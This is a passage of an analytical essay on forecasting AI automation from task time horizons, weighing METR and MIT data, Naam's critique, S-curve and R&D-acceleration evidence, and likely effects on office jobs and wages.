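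The method makes sense only if the success curve is fairly steep. Then a model with a one-year horizon does nearly all shorter work dependably, and a company could plausibly do without people. On a flat curve, a model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models in the MIT study had a 50% horizon of most of a working year, but an 80% horizon of no more than about five minutes. The 50% horizon alone would not have justified replacing an office's staff.

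By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself listed serious weaknesses in the method. No one knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much doubling times will shorten, which can greatly change the predicted date.

The group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and expected an Automated Coder when it reached 20. He expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months, so its rise from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The uplift method avoids success curves but relies heavily on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

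All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Their forecasts have also changed a lot. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate in August had been 70–90%.

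### Naam's objection

Naam argues that forecasts of this kind greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real work, citing figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Naam converts models' scores on it into time horizons like METR's. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, the ratios are 111 and 114.

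For the strongest models of September 1, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The size of the gap matters less for a forecast than whether it grows. With a four-month doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would reach any given time horizon on real work 20 months later than on METR's tasks. This delay is substantial, but someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 would only have to change the date to 2030. If the gap keeps widening, the delay grows too, so adding a fixed number of months would not correct the forecast.

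One could report either rapid growth or near stagnation from the same four OpenAI success rates, which cover two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and October. Extending a line through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The extension is fragile because it goes well below the shortest task in either band. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 23 minutes. But the result agrees with Naam's figures, and frontier-only progress would produce a curve that flattens in this way.

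Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The converted horizons are estimates, and METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the 26.7-hour figure deserves little weight. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain some of the difference between the 133-fold and 33-fold gaps, but not the 33-fold gap itself, because that comparison matches the models.

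The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. Researchers may delegate work that nobody could finish, because the instructions are incomplete or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of tasks were like that, then on a curve with METR's slope the 50% horizon would fall by about a third and the 80% horizon by more than four fifths. At 20%, AI would have no 80% horizon, however capable it became. The 80% horizon on real work is therefore a poor measure of ability unless we also know how often people fail at the same tasks. It is a better measure of how much checking a company still needs, because somebody has to find the failures whatever caused them.

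Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap than Naam's later essay. It puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's, with no sign that the difference was growing quickly. It puts the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks at around 20 times METR's. Horizons on these two kinds of work would then differ by a factor of at least 40, all within software, so forecasters could reach very different automation dates depending on which kind they extrapolate from.

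Naam's evidence is strong against the assumption that a company can hand AI any job shorter than METR's time horizon. It is weaker on the pace of progress, because the log-odds that OpenAI's agents would succeed on two-to-four-hour tasks rose nearly as fast as the log-odds for models on METR's tests.

### If growth follows an S-curve

No horizon can keep doubling forever. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose an alternative to exponential growth, an S-curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

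The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart until late. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling AI has reached. When the horizon is a tenth of its eventual maximum, it still grows at 90% of its original rate, and the 10% slowdown is easily lost in noisy data. At half the maximum, the growth rate has halved, which would be obvious.

So far, progress has accelerated rather than slowed. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results, tested each on results left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. This rules out a ceiling close to the horizons of early 2026, though not a much higher one. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, and gains from a new training method could follow their own S-curve, adding to overall progress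 for a few years and then leveling off.

This S-curve differs from the one in the MIT projection, where the success rate on each task follows an S-curve because it can't exceed 100%, even though its log-odds rise at a constant pace. In Ge and colleagues' hypothesis, the underlying ability itself follows an S-curve.

If progress hit a ceiling under the wave pattern, AI would do short tasks dependably and people would keep the long ones. Under the tide pattern, if success rates levelled off around 85%, an employer who needed 95% couldn't hand over tasks of any length, and people would go on checking all of the AI's work.

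### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. Its main finding, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

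The evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

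Even so, the finding casts doubt on a constant-pace projection. If the yearly gain on the MIT tasks had doubled in October 2025, the leading models would reach 90% on 24-hour tasks in autumn 2027 instead of summer 2029, and they would be at 98% instead of 91% by the start of 2030. With a 1.4-fold increase, they would reach 90% in mid-2028, so the supposed upper bound would be too low in both cases.

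However, it is very uncertain whether the increase applies to office work, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where new training methods probably help soonest.

The acceleration might also continue to grow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Part of the progress in AI comes from extra computing power, which hasn't accelerated, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Those improvements require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that two- to threefold gain, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so the speedup has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that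 Anthropic's staff report.

If better models speed up research, progress compounds, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The weak point is the step from labour to progress. The argument that requires a tenfold speedup today also implies that the next doubling of the pace would require a far larger one. METR published no figures showing whether Anthropic is close to that.

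Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied an under 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's report. A surprise that large is an equally good reason to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the model they now use to turn it into dates.

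### If progress is frontier-only

The forecast that AI will fully automate white-collar work within about a year depends on the assumption that an AI able to do research can soon do everything else. Under frontier-only progress, research would speed up, but most office work would change little.

In the invented example at the start, frontier-only progress raised success from 70% to 72% on one-hour tasks and from 5% to 30% on 100-hour tasks. For the firm that checks and rewrites hour-long reports, the new model saves just over a minute per report. Now suppose a laboratory has plenty of 100-hour problems to try, and a researcher needs two hours to tell whether the AI has solved one. With the old model, the researcher would spend 40 hours checking attempts for each success. With the new one, it would take less than seven, so the laboratory would get six times as many successes per hour of checking.

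Ordinary work would therefore still need human checkers, who might be busier than before because AI would produce more for them to read. Benchmarks and scientific discoveries would be a bad guide to employment, because AI could prove famous theorems while companies still needed a person to match invoices to orders.

AI research already resembles this in some ways. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that people still set priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures of activity. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

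Frontier-only progress may also be temporary. Faster research could produce ways to train AI on work that is hard to verify, and the routine failures might then disappear quickly. The most important disagreement between Naam and the AI Futures Project is probably about whether this will happen, and data on coding and mathematics can't resolve it.

### From tasks to jobs

Even a correct forecast of AI's performance on tasks isn't enough to predict its effect on jobs. Most jobs contain steps that AI can't do, such as visiting a site, calming a customer or taking legal responsibility. If AI does the work that fills 80% of a clerk's hours, the clerk can handle five times as much work. The firm then needs one clerk instead of five, unless lower prices bring in more business. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change instead of disappearing.

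AI also has to get several steps in a row right before a firm can let it work unsupervised. If a process has five steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds only 77% of the time. A firm that wants 95% overall needs about 99% on each step. At the MIT pace, going from 95% to 99% takes another four years. A person who checks the work between steps can make the process usable much sooner, but the firm has to keep paying that person.

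The effect on wages depends on which parts of a job AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automating the simpler parts of an occupation can raise wages, because fewer people can do the more skilled work that remains. Automating the expert parts can lower wages by opening the job to people with less training. A wave that starts with short tasks would often automate simple work first, although short tasks aren't always simple. Frontier-only progress would tend to automate the expert parts first, which would hurt a senior tax adviser's pay but have little effect on an invoice clerk's.

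Adoption costs delay automation under either pattern. A firm has to collect the information that the MIT survey already provided, connect it to the AI and sometimes meet regulatory requirements. These costs are hardest on small firms, which have fewer tasks to spread them over. Running the AI can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day for the heaviest users among AI researchers. A company may be willing to pay that much to develop a better model, but is unlikely to pay it for routine work such as invoicing.

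Employment data can't yet show which pattern is under way, since economists still disagree about whether many people have lost jobs to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of young workers had fallen behind in the American occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no change in earnings or hours in Denmark. Weaker hiring of young people would fit a wave that has passed the short tasks firms give to beginners. It would also fit a rising tide if firms respond to gradual improvement by cutting hiring before they dismiss anyone. It might fit frontier-only progress too, if senior staff use AI for difficult work and so have time to do the routine work themselves. To separate these explanations, economists would need to know how long the affected tasks take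 and how reliably AI does them, but they usually sort occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much AI could help.
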